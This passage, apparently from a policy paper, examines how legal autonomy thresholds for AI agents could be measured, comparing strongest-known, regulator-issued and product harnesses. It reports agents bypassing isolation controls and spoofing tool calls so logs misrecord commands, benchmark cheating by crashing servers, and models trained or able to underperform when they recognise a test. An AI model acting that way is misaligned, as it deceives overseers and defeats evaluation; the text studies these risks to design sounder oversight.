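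*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU, recommends dividing the tasks into three sets. Evaluators use two to five tasks for exploration, 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. The document calls tuning on the data used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It formally excludes tests of agents, because they raise further problems such as harness design, but notes that many of its practices apply to them too.

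Applied to an autonomy test, the search would run roughly like this:

1. The evaluators run a plain harness on the exploration tasks and read the logs.
2. They repair failures that reveal nothing about the model's ability, such as a dropped connection or an answer in the wrong format.
3. They try different prompts, planning steps and ways of managing memory on the tuning tasks, and keep a record of every version.
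4. They freeze the best version and run it once on tasks that nobody has used for tuning.

The third step could go on forever, so a statute needs a stopping rule. The simplest rule is a fixed amount of time. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations under the Code, including design, debugging and analysis. A fixed period would give firms certainty, but the team that raised GPT-4o's score from 40% to 92% took five weeks. Stopping after 20 business days, or four weeks, might have produced a much lower score.

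Evaluators could instead stop when their changes no longer help much, for example after ten in a row that each add less than 2 percentage points to the success rate. But they can't measure such small gains reliably. With 75 tuning tasks and a success rate near one half, the standard error of a single score is almost 6 points. A plateau may also mean only that this team has run out of ideas.

A challenge period deals with the second problem better. The evaluators publish or share their best harness, and an independent team gets a fixed time, perhaps a month, to beat it on the tuning tasks. If a competent team can't beat it in that time, any stronger method probably takes a lot of resources or is obscure. Both teams could still have missed a simple trick, but a court would at least have a definite result to examine.

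The search needs to be exhaustive only for models below the threshold. Once one known harness has produced a reliable score above it, the restriction applies whatever else the evaluators find, because further work can only raise S(M). For a model below the threshold, every extra week of searching might change the outcome, so the developer has a strong interest in stopping early. That is a reason to give the search to somebody else. The Code already requires independent external evaluations as well as the provider's own, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the provider can't find a qualified evaluator.

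### Why the best observed score is too high

Scores depend partly on luck, so even an honest evaluator who tries many harnesses and reports the best result tends to pick a lucky one.

Suppose ten harnesses are equally good, each with a true success rate of 45%, and each one attempts 100 tasks. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of each observed score is

σ = √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.050

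or 5 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is

0.45 + 1.54 × 0.050 ≈ 0.527

or about 52.7%. No harness in the set is that good. If the threshold were 50 tasks out of 100, a single harness would reach it by luck about 18% of the time, but at least one of the ten would reach it about 87% of the time. With 100 harnesses the expected best score rises to about 57.5%, so the bias grows as the search becomes more thorough.

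If the tasks are all about equally long and b is 1, an error that raises the success rate from 45% to 52.7% raises both the odds of success and the measured time horizon by about 36%. A true horizon of 16 hours would be measured as almost 22, above the 20-hour threshold in the earlier example.

In practice the ten harnesses would usually attempt the same 100 tasks, which reduces the bias. An unusually easy set of tasks raises all ten scores together and gives no harness an advantage over the others. If ρ is the correlation between the harnesses' errors, the bias is

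1.54 × σ × √(1 − ρ)

With ρ at 0.5, the expected best score is about 50.4% instead of 52.7%. The error shared by all the harnesses remains and can push the result up or down, but choosing the best harness no longer adds to it.

Using fresh tasks for the final score removes the selection bias. The evaluators choose a harness on the tuning tasks and then run it on new ones. The luck that made it look best doesn't carry over, so its expected score is 45% again. Each set of final tasks can be used only once, because if a firm or a regulator dislikes the result, changes the harness and runs the same tasks again, they have become tuning tasks.

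Scoring only on fresh tasks, however, makes the score less precise. If 25 of 100 tasks are left for the final score, its standard error is about 10 points, which is far too large for a legal decision. Reducing it to 2.5 points takes about 400 fresh tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tuning tasks usually matters more. A legal test should probably fix the size of the final set first.

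A small tuning set can also lead evaluators to choose the wrong harness. Suppose nine harnesses have a true success rate of 45% and the tenth has 55%. With 100 tuning tasks and independent errors, the best harness scores highest only about two times in three, so the chosen harness averages about 52% on fresh tasks, below the 55% that the rule is meant to measure. The retest gives an unbiased score for the chosen harness, which may not be the strongest. More tuning tasks, or a second round among the leading harnesses, would reduce this error.

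### Fair notice under criminal penalties

A person should be able to find out in advance what the criminal law forbids. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague for ordinary people to understand, and the European Convention on Human Rights has a similar foreseeability requirement. Under a law with penalties like those in S. 5493, a defendant would argue that "the best elicitation known at the time" is too vague.

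A court would not necessarily strike down the rule for being vague in borderline cases. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld criminal penalties under the Sherman Antitrust Act even though guilt could depend on how unreasonable a restraint of trade was, a matter of degree. But a business accused under that law at least knows its own conduct, whereas guilt under the strongest-known rule may depend on a harness the developer could not have known about.

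The worst case is a stronger harness that appears after a model's release. A developer could publish a model's weights in June, after a careful search finds a time horizon of 16 hours, and in September a student could post a harness that raises it to 22 hours. Thousands of people would have copies by then, and if the law bans possessing a model with that time horizon, they would all become offenders without doing anything. The regulator would have good reason to act because the danger has increased, but punishing people for the months before September would be indefensible.

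A statute can avoid most of this by fixing the set of known harnesses and methods in advance. The regulator could keep a public register of them, and each test would use the register as it stood on a stated date, say 60 days before the test. A later discovery would lead to a retest and time to comply. Criminal liability could be limited to people who knew that a model had exceeded the threshold. The drawback is that some models will stay on the market for a while after somebody has shown that they exceed the threshold.

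Cryptography offers a precedent for a legal standard that depends on current knowledge. A cipher has n-bit security if the best known attack needs about 2^n operations. Nobody has proved that the widely used ciphers have no faster attack, so the number depends on the attacks found so far, and a new discovery can lower it. Regulators still rely on it. The EU Code calls for encrypting unreleased model weights, where appropriate, with "at least 256-bit security".

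Even AES-256, the obvious choice of cipher, would fail a literal reading of that requirement. In 2011 cryptographers published an attack on it that takes about 2^254.4 operations, roughly a third of 2^256. The attack has no practical importance, and firms keep using AES-256 because standards bodies publish lists of the algorithms that count as meeting each level. These bodies also give notice of changes, as when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced in 2011 that federal agencies would have to stop creating digital signatures with 1024-bit RSA keys after 2013.

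The register of harnesses would serve the same purpose for an autonomy test, but it would be harder to maintain. Cryptographers choose key lengths with such a large margin that an attack three times as fast makes no practical difference, whereas a better harness can easily move a model across a threshold. A published attack on AES also applies to everyone who uses it, but elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, according to the AI Security Institute, so evaluators would have to retest the register's leading entries on each new model.

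## Requiring a harness issued by the regulator

A regulator could search for a good harness once, freeze the result and run every firm's model in it. In the notation used above, if R is the reference harness, a model's legal score is

S(M) = B(M, R)

The formula has no maximum, so nobody has to decide which harnesses count as known. If someone publishes a stronger harness, scores stay the same until the regulator issues a new version of R. But the regulator has to specify R exactly enough that two laboratories run the same harness. It also has to choose R well, because every model's legal status will depend on it.

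### What the regulator would have to freeze

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides a harness into eight components. It includes a component only if it recurs across systems, can fail separately from the others and could plausibly change capability, safety, auditability or cost. The paper aims to provide a common format for describing harnesses and leaves their design to whoever builds them. A regulator could turn the format into a rule by prescribing the value of each entry. The right-hand column below applies the scheme to an autonomy test.

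| Component | What it controls | What a reference harness would fix |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | How the agent divides a task, orders its actions and stops | The loop, any planning or review step, the stopping rule |
| Context and memory | What the model sees and what carries over between turns | When and how the harness shortens the record |
| Tool and action interfaces | Which actions exist and how a reply becomes an action | Tool names, descriptions, input formats and error messages |
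| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions and procedures | The exact text of every prompt |
| Sandboxing | Which files, networks and processes the agent can reach | The virtual machine and its network limits |
| Permission model | Which actions are automatic, need approval or are forbidden | A list of allowed actions, with no approval step |
| Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks on the output and records of the run | The checks available before submission, the log format |
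| Execution runtime and lifecycle management | Checkpoints, retries and timeouts | The budget, the number of retries, every time limit |

Some of these seemingly minor values could decide whether an agent completes a task. In an example Gertler and colleagues compiled from Claude Code's documentation, a shell command times out after 120 seconds by default, and the user can raise the limit to 600. An agent that needs to run a three-minute set of software checks will get a result only if the limit is raised.

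Product harnesses often pause for a person's approval before a risky action, but in an autonomy test nobody is there to give it. R therefore needs permissions that allow or refuse each kind of action in advance, and it has to rely on the sandbox for containment. Gertler and colleagues list permissions and sandboxing separately because an agent inside a sound sandbox can still delete files it had no authority to delete.

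The budget could be set in dollars or in tokens. A dollar limit is closest to what a user cares about, but the amount of work it buys changes whenever a developer changes its prices, and a firm that wanted a low score could raise its list price to end the run sooner. A token limit avoids that problem, although different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. A token limit well above what successful runs normally need is probably the least bad choice.

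A completed description in this format would not be enough to rebuild a harness. Gertler and colleagues would let firms keep source code and private prompts out of the public record, which is reasonable for a commercial product. A regulator that issues a required harness would have to release its code and prompts, with a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of the files) so that laboratories can check they have the right version.

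The adapter, the code that translates between a model and R, cannot be identical for every firm because providers' interfaces differ in how they accept tool descriptions, return requests for actions and report errors. The software defect in Starace's study occurred in this translation.

A sensible rule would let an adapter translate messages but not add advice or repeat failed actions. The developer could write the adapter, since the developer knows the interface best, and the regulator could run a few public tasks to check that no messages go missing. The rule should also cover where the model runs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different providers may serve the same model with different context lengths or at reduced numerical precision, which can materially change its capabilities.

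R also has to stay fixed during the run, but some agents edit their own instructions and tools. Gertler and colleagues propose recording the configuration at the start, every material change, and the state at the end, somewhere the agent can't write. Even a protected record can be wrong, however. Gertler and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity evaluations. An independent investigation found that agents had spoofed tool calls, so that the recorded command differed from the one the system executed. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained spoofing, all of it small-scale. A legal test would therefore need a second record, generated outside the agent's reach.

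### Shared frameworks and prescribed agents

Government institutes have already built much of the software that a reference harness would need. The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations, in 2024. Inspect loads tasks, calls models from many providers, runs their tools in isolated containers, keeps logs and scores results. Other institutes and private evaluators use it.

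A statute that required tests "in Inspect" would still not specify the harness. Inspect comes with a ready-made agent in the style of ReAct, but evaluators can replace it with their own or run a product such as Claude Code inside Inspect. They can also change the ready-made agent's settings. A model finishes a task by calling a tool that submits its answer, and if it stops calling tools before then, the agent by default sends it a message urging it to continue. If evaluators reword that message or switch it off, a model that tends to give up early might score quite differently.

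Engineers also use the word "harness" for software that gives out tasks and grades the answers, which adds to the confusion. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) distinguishes an agent harness, which works during the task, from an evaluation harness, which works afterwards. Inspect can do both jobs. A reference-harness rule has to prescribe the agent harness, because a common evaluation harness only ensures that everyone marks the answers in the same way.

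American guidance also does not prescribe an agent. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary and voluntary, with agent systems in its scope. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) recommended that the draft address evaluation for certification, since regulators and insurers increasingly use the results.

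According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft's principles for designing a test are comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimization. Comparability favours using one harness for every model, while performance optimization favours adjusting the harness to each. The International Network's guidance on the same tension is to score every model the same way, but to let the goal of the evaluation determine how far to standardize the prompts and settings used for generation. That is good advice for researchers, who can choose a goal, but in a legal test the legislature has to choose it. If a guideline leaves the goal open, a firm can't tell which side of the threshold its model is on.

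In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI staff members Hamin and Edelman suggest that each benchmark standardize what agents may and may not use. This would fix only part of the environment and leave the agent's loop, prompts and memory to the evaluator. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's logs for the kinds of cheating described earlier. On one internal benchmark of software vulnerabilities, at least 4.8% of the logs contained a success due to cheating, usually because the model had crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

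The international network has also run joint tests, the third of which, in July 2025, covered agents. Singapore's institute led the work on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and the British institute led that on cyberattacks. The participants were more interested in the methods than in the models' scores, which was sensible at that stage, but the exercise produced lessons for evaluators and no common agent. None of this published work provides a reference harness, although an agency could assemble one from Inspect and a frozen configuration within months.

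### What American lawmakers have written about method

S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. The programme would "offer standardized and classified testing", which sounds like a reference harness. It would also need protocols that "match or exceed" the techniques people are expected to use to get round a model's safeguards, and testers as skilled as sophisticated attackers. These requirements are closer to a rule that tests use the strongest known harness.

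The bill can call for both because it has no pass mark. Its fine of at least $1 million a day applies to a developer that refuses to take part, or deploys a system without taking part, whatever the system's score. A later law with a pass mark would have to specify which kind of test determines whether a system passes. The bill would give the department the means to run either kind, since it could request a developer's model weights, code and the "interface engine or other implementation" of the system.

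The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would establish CAISI in law. CAISI would catalogue existing evaluation methods, test how well they work and develop new ones, so it would be the natural body to maintain a reference harness. But its standards would be voluntary, and each large developer would set its own risk thresholds. The draft also bars governments from using information a firm gives CAISI about an activity to regulate that activity. If this covers results from a model the firm submits for testing, CAISI could issue and run a reference harness, but no agency could act on the score.

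Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), comes closer to an official capability threshold. It directs agencies to create a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order does not mention a harness, and it covers hacking ability rather than autonomy in general. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out its use as authority for mandatory licences.

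### The argument for one official instrument

Comparability is the most obvious attraction. With α for a model's average advantage and γ for the interaction between model and harness, as before, the expected scores of models A and C in R differ by

(α_A − α_C) + (γ_AR − γ_CR)

When every model runs in the same harness, the harness's average advantage cancels out, which is an improvement over a test in which each firm uses a different one. But a harness can still suit some models better than others. In Starace's data, with the spoiled attempts counted as failures, Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 was 26 points larger in planner-then-executor than in ReAct, and a regulator could have required either harness for every model. A common harness therefore makes scores comparable in the sense that anyone can say exactly what was done to each model, but it doesn't isolate the quality of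 the model.

The argument from legal certainty is better. A developer can download R, run it on an unfinished model and find out roughly how the model scores before committing more money. If the threshold is 20 hours and the model reaches 12, the developer has a comfortable margin, which no one else's private harness can change. This removes most of the fair-notice problems of the strongest-known rule. Chance still affects the result for a model close to the threshold, and the official tasks would have to differ from the practice tasks, but a court could deal with both problems.

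Certainty also helps the legislature, because it can enact the threshold and the harness together. The regulator could run a range of existing models in R before the law takes effect and show legislators which ones would fall on each side of a proposed threshold, so that they could adjust it.

The last part of the argument is that nobody with a stake in the result should choose the harness. A developer facing a restriction wants a harness in which its own model does badly, and its competitors want the opposite. A regulator has no model to sell, but it may have interests of its own or depend on interested parties. For example, the House draft would let CAISI collect fees from large developers to recover its costs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the executive order has the NSA's director both write the standard and judge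 who meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres do the technical assessment and that the agencies keep the final decision. The same division would suit a reference harness, with one body maintaining the code and another running the tests.

Impartial officials can also choose a poor harness. Gertler and colleagues cite a mobile-app development benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 12% in the commercial harness Cursor and 2% in the open-source OpenCode. A regulator looking for a neutral, freely available harness might well have picked OpenCode. The sixfold ratio is imprecise, however, because the benchmark has only 50 tasks and the scores reflect six successes against one.

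### Models trained for a different interface

Developers increasingly train their models inside particular harnesses, as Gertler and colleagues note, so the boundary between model and harness is no longer sharp. The training rewards the model for completing tasks with a specific set of tools, so it learns habits that suit those tools. For example, OpenAI has trained models to edit files by writing patches in its own format, whereas Anthropic's editing tool has the model quote the exact text to replace. A model trained on one format can follow written instructions for the other, but it is likely to make more mistakes, and each failed edit uses up steps.

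If R uses one firm's format, other firms' models start at a disadvantage. The regulator could reduce this problem by offering only a command line, which every leading model has learned to use in training and which is enough to read, edit and run files. Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly the same on SWE-bench Verified in a minimal harness as in an elaborate one, which suggests that a strong model may lose little with only a command line on familiar kinds of task. On long tasks, where memory and recovery from errors matter more, a test with only a command line could understate what the model does in the product its developer sells.

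Another remedy is to let each developer supply its preferred tools through the adapter. That would improve the fit, but every allowance gives the developer more control over the result. A developer that can choose the editing tool will also ask to choose how the harness shortens the record, since it trained the model with its own method for that too. With enough of these allowances, the reference harness would in effect be the developer's own. A reasonable limit would be to let developers change the format of an action that R already offers, such as editing a file, but not add a new action, a reminder or a check.

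### Tuning to the published harness

Developers tune their models to score high on ordinary benchmarks, but a developer facing a restriction would gain from a low score. Suppose the threshold is 20 hours, and a model reaches 24 hours in its developer's product and 16 in R. This gap can arise without any impropriety if the developer trained the model for its customers, who use the product, and never trained it with R. But the developer also has no reason to close the gap, because fixing a weakness that appears only in R would trigger the restriction.

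A firm could also widen the gap on purpose, for example by training its model to ask for clarification whenever the instructions are worded like R's. A customer using the product would answer and the work would continue, but nobody answers in an autonomy test, so the run would stall until the time limit. The firm could defend the behavior as politeness, and proving the real motive would require internal documents.

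A firm could also commit fraud by training a model to perform worse when it reads the regulator's published prompt. Researchers have done the reverse with "password-locked" models, which show their full ability only when the prompt contains a certain string. Even if nobody intends it, a model may recognize a well-known test and behave differently in it.

The incentive is weaker for a firm that markets its model as capable, since a poor official score might embarrass it in front of customers. But most customers would judge the model by its results in the product, and the firm could advertise those alongside a reassuring result in R.

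### The European emissions test

Regulators have seen this happen with cars, which also have to score low on an official test. From the 1990s until 2017, European authorities measured emissions on the New European Driving Cycle, a fixed sequence of speeds that a car drove on rollers in a laboratory. The cycle lasted just under 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometres at an average of about 34 kilometres an hour, with very gentle acceleration. It was in nearly every respect a reference harness, and every manufacturer knew the sequence to the second.

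The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official carbon dioxide figures with drivers' fuel records. It found that cars sold in 2001 emitted about 8% more on the road than in the test, and that the gap had grown to about 40% by the mid-2010s. Driving habits had not changed nearly enough to explain the growth. Most of it came from lawful use of the test's tolerances, such as preparing an especially light and smooth-running car for the measurements that set the resistance of the rollers. Some came from real improvements that saved fuel on the road but saved more in the test. For example, an engine that switches off when the car stops saves more in the test because the car stands still for about a quarter of the time.

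Volkswagen went much further. Its software used the steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure to detect when a diesel car was undergoing a laboratory test, and turned the full emission controls on only then. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The laboratory tests did not expose it, and repeating them would have produced the same clean result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. The US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused the company in September 2015.

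The European Union replaced the old cycle with a longer and faster one from 2017, and tightened the tolerances. It also added a test on public roads for nitrogen oxides and fine particles. The road test must last 90 to 120 minutes and include roughly fixed shares of urban, rural and motorway driving, but the exact trip differs each time. The new laboratory cycle did not close the gap in carbon dioxide. In 2024 the European Commission found, using on-board meters, that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about 20% more on the road than their official figures.

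The parallel with AI is good but imperfect. A car has the same engine in the laboratory and on the road, whereas a model tested in R lacks its usual harness, so some gap would exist even if every firm were honest. The car industry took more than ten years to open a gap of 40%, but an AI developer could probably do it between two releases, because retraining a model is quicker than redesigning an engine. The car authorities kept a repeatable laboratory test for comparing cars and added a second test that was harder to prepare for. AI regulators could do the same with two harnesses.

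### Secrecy and variation

For a regulator that wants to prevent tuning, keeping the tasks secret is more attractive than keeping R secret. If the harness is public and the tasks are secret, a firm can practise with the harness used in the test but can't train on the answers. NIST has started a similar programme, at first for models that handle images as well as text. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme keeps developers' models from seeing the test data in advance.

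Keeping the harness secret would remove the legal certainty that was the best reason for R. A developer could not check its model before the official test, and a defendant could not show that the harness had a fault, such as a dropped error message, unless a court ordered disclosure. The secret would also be hard to keep. A harness works by sending text to the model, so if the model runs on the developer's own servers, the first official test would put every prompt and tool description in the developer's logs. To prevent this, the regulator would have to run the model on its own machines and so hold the model's weights, which are among the most valuable files in the industry.

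The framework under Executive Order 14409 gives some idea of how official secrecy can work in practice. Officials finished it in August 2026 and showed it to participating companies, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that they did not plan to publish it. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that it was still unpublished. After the group Protect Democracy sued, the government released 132 pages of records, but Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) said these revealed the framework only "very partly". Earlier in the year, the administration had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026).

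Secrecy may be justified for a hacking test, because its details could help attackers and nobody can be imprisoned over the result. The same arrangement would be counterproductive for a reference harness, because it would hide the harness from the outside researchers who might catch firms tuning their models to it, but not from the firms themselves. A university laboratory caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests by comparing its own measurements with a published limit.

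Random variation looks more promising. The regulator would publish R and the rules for varying it, much as the European road test has published rules but no fixed route. For each official run, a program would randomly pick one of many wordings of the instructions, rename the tools and change the order in which the prompt lists them. A model trained to do badly on one particular prompt would then rarely or never be given that prompt. Firms could still practise by generating variants from the same rules.

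This would add noise. The Princeton researchers tested 14 leading models and found that agents often cope well with technical failures but can be thrown by a harmless rewording of the request. If scores varied between wordings with a standard deviation of 5 points, a single draw could easily push a model over the threshold. Averaging over ten wordings would reduce that part of the error to

5 / √10 ≈ 1.6 points

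Evaluators can do this without adding runs by dividing the planned ones among the wordings. But this hides only the harness's wording. A firm could still neglect the way R manages memory or handles errors, which stays the same in every variant, and that weakness would show up only when someone ran the model in a different harness.

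## Testing the developer's own product

A firm may neglect the regulator's harness, but it has every commercial reason to make its own product work well. The product-harness rule relies on that. If P is the harness that a model's developer ships to customers, the legal score is

S(M) = B(M, P)

The developer's own harness (P) differs between firms and includes the default settings that ship with the model. The regulator doesn't have to design a harness or search for the strongest one, but it does have to decide what counts as the product, which is harder than it sounds.

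### How a model and a harness come to fit each other

A developer can train a model in the developer's own harness and also adjust that harness to suit the model, for example by rewording a tool's description. An outside evaluator can usually adjust only the harness, so the developer's product may bring out abilities that a general harness does not.

For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, ran OpenAI's models on the benchmark's 731 public tasks in two harnesses, Codex and Terminus 2, which gives the model only a command line. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in Codex and 50.5% in Terminus 2. Codex's lead was larger for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini (12 points) and GPT-5.4 nano (15 points), and for the older GPT-5 (25 points).

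A good fit between model and harness would produce gains like these, but Codex may also be a better harness for any model. CAIS reports no other firm's model in Codex, so the experiment can't separate β, the harness's average advantage, from γ, the part specific to the pair. Zhang and colleagues cite a case that bears more directly on γ. A harness tuned around one model scored lower when paired with another, though the second model may have been weaker.

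Developers also choose how closely to fit a model to their own harness. The Chinese developer MiniMax built its training system to work with any harness, so that its models would cope with unfamiliar ones. It reports that its open-weight model M2.5 scored 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, 79.7% in a harness called Droid and 76.1% in OpenCode. For such a model, the product rule and the reference-harness rule might give nearly the same result.

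### The argument for testing what people use

If a statute forbids the sale of systems above a threshold, the test should measure the systems that customers use, because the harm the statute is meant to prevent comes from them. Testing with a reference harness gives false reassurance about something anyone can buy if it understates the product's abilities, and leads the regulator to restrict the product for an ability customers don't get if it overstates them.

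The rule also gives developers fair notice, since a firm can always test its own product before release. Outsiders can check the official result by buying a subscription, which they can't do with a secret government harness or a rival's private one. The EU Code takes a similar approach by requiring elicitation to match a model's expected use.

The argument suits a restriction on sale better than a law such as S. 5493, which also covers development and possession. The argument is weaker for models that customers can connect to their own software.

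The regulator would also have to change some of the product's settings for the test, because nobody is present to answer questions or approve risky steps. A statute should list which changes it allows. Only testing can show whether a product still performs well under those conditions.

### METR's comparison

METR compared developers' products with its own general harnesses in February 2026. It already had time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and then measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on the same task suite.

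Triframe is the most elaborate of the four. Before every action, it calls the model once for strategic advice, several times in parallel to propose actions, and several more times to rate the proposals. It then takes the highest-rated action. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code is a loop that can start further agents to search code or plan. Both products give the model much longer instructions than METR's harnesses do, and tell it to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

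METR compared the time horizons using a bootstrap, which creates many artificial data sets by drawing at random, with replacement, from the real results. It then recomputed both horizons for each set. Claude Code's horizon was longer than ReAct's in 50.7% of the sets, and Codex's was longer than Triframe's in 14.5%.

The first figure is close to 50%, so it favours neither harness. The second leans towards Triframe. By the usual 5% standard, a difference is significant only if one harness wins in fewer than 2.5% or more than 97.5% of samples, and neither result meets that standard.

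A figure near 50% means that the two estimates were close together, but it doesn't show how far apart the true values might be. METR concludes that these products don't make "a huge difference" to the time horizon, which is reasonable for its own research. That may not be enough for a legal test, because a harness that raises the horizon by half could still put a model over the threshold.

METR gave each model the same token budget in both harnesses, 8 million tokens per attempt for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. A product that uses more tokens could run out before it finishes, so METR plotted how each time horizon grew with the tokens spent, counting unfinished attempts as failures. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off. When METR reran that combination with 32 million tokens per attempt, the preliminary result barely changed.

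The tested products also differed slightly from what customers get. METR added messages about the remaining token budget, except on one of 69 families of tasks, and made the products retry requests that timed out. It then read the logs of tasks on which a product had done much worse than METR's own harness. Some of those failures occurred because the scoring code rejected correct answers that contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. This check could only help the products, since it began with the tasks where they had done badly, but they still didn't outperform METR's harness.

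METR compared each product with the general harness, ReAct or Triframe, that appeared stronger for its model, which put the products at a disadvantage. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 appeared to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

METR names some further limits. GPT-5-Codex, a special version of GPT-5, might use Codex much better than GPT-5 does, although METR doubts that it would more than double the time horizon. METR also thinks that small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, could moderately improve results in both products.

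Other METR tests had similar results. METR had tried Claude Code with Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 and seen no major improvement. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model named after the Codex product, METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in its own harness and estimated less than an hour in Codex. The two figures come from slightly different sets of tasks, so their ratio is rough.

METR now considers developers' own products when it chooses a harness. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it tries a new model on a small development set and picks a suitable harness from a list that includes ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex. This is closer to a modest version of the strongest-known rule than to a rule requiring the regulator's harness or the developer's own.

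### Benchmarks on which the product did better

The 9.5-point gain that Zhang and colleagues cite for Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro is the difference between 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The lower score comes from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's official leaderboard, which lists it with a margin of 3.6 points either way.

The higher number is much harder to trace. Zhang and colleagues took it from Morph, a company that sells a search tool for coding agents. Quesma (2026) includes it in a chart of scores that are nearly all self-reported, without describing a method. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) reports that Augment Code, which sells a coding agent called Auggie, got a lower score when it ran Claude Code on the same benchmark.

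| Harness for Claude Opus 4.5 | Source of the score | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | Scale Labs | 45.9% |
| Claude Code | Joobandi | 49.8% |
| Cursor | Joobandi | 50.2% |
| Terminus 2 | CAIS | 51.4% |
| Auggie | Joobandi | 51.8% |
| Claude Code | Quesma, self-reported | 55.4% |

Augment Code competes with Claude Code and gains from a low score for it, so its figure should also be treated with some caution. But CAIS has no product to sell, and it got 51.4% with a bare command line. Claude Code raises the score by 9.5 points or lowers it by nearly 2, depending on which rows one compares, so the 9.5-point gain is poor evidence that the product gets more out of the model than a good general harness would.

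CORE-Bench provides a stronger case. It tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. In the Hard version, the agent must also install all the necessary software. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had tested many models in its own harness, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then submitted a harness that used Claude Code. The team checked the results and reported them in December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

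| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows one run for each of these pairs. With 45 tasks, a score near one half has a standard error of about 7 points, so the changes for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 could be luck, but the 36-point gain for Opus 4.5 is too large to be luck. Extra computation doesn't explain that gain either, because the run in Claude Code cost $87 and the runs in CORE-Agent cost more than $150.

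Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code later rose to 95%, after the team removed a task that nobody could reproduce any more and accepted correct answers that its grading program had rejected. The leaderboard lists no regraded score for CORE-Agent, so the fair comparison is still 42% with CORE-Agent against 78% with Claude Code.

The team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. If the second explanation is right, any harness with less detailed instructions might have done as well, even one the model wasn't tuned for. Running Opus 4.5 in a few other modern harnesses would help to decide between the two explanations.

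### Why the results differ

The sharpest contrast is with GPT-5, which gained 25 points on SWE-bench Pro when CAIS moved it from Terminus 2 to Codex, although METR found Codex no better than Triframe. Much of this contrast probably comes from the harnesses Codex was compared with. Terminus 2 does little more than pass commands to a terminal, whereas Triframe compares several possible actions at every step, so both findings could easily be right. Similarly, Claude Code beat an ageing CORE-Agent by a wide margin but only matched ReAct.

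The tasks differ as well. SWE-bench Pro and CORE-Bench give the agent a folder of existing code and a definite job to do in it, which is what people buy coding products for. METR's suite also has tasks from machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of them, the agent could query a function only a limited number of times, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code repeatedly used most of its queries on an automated script that didn't print the results.

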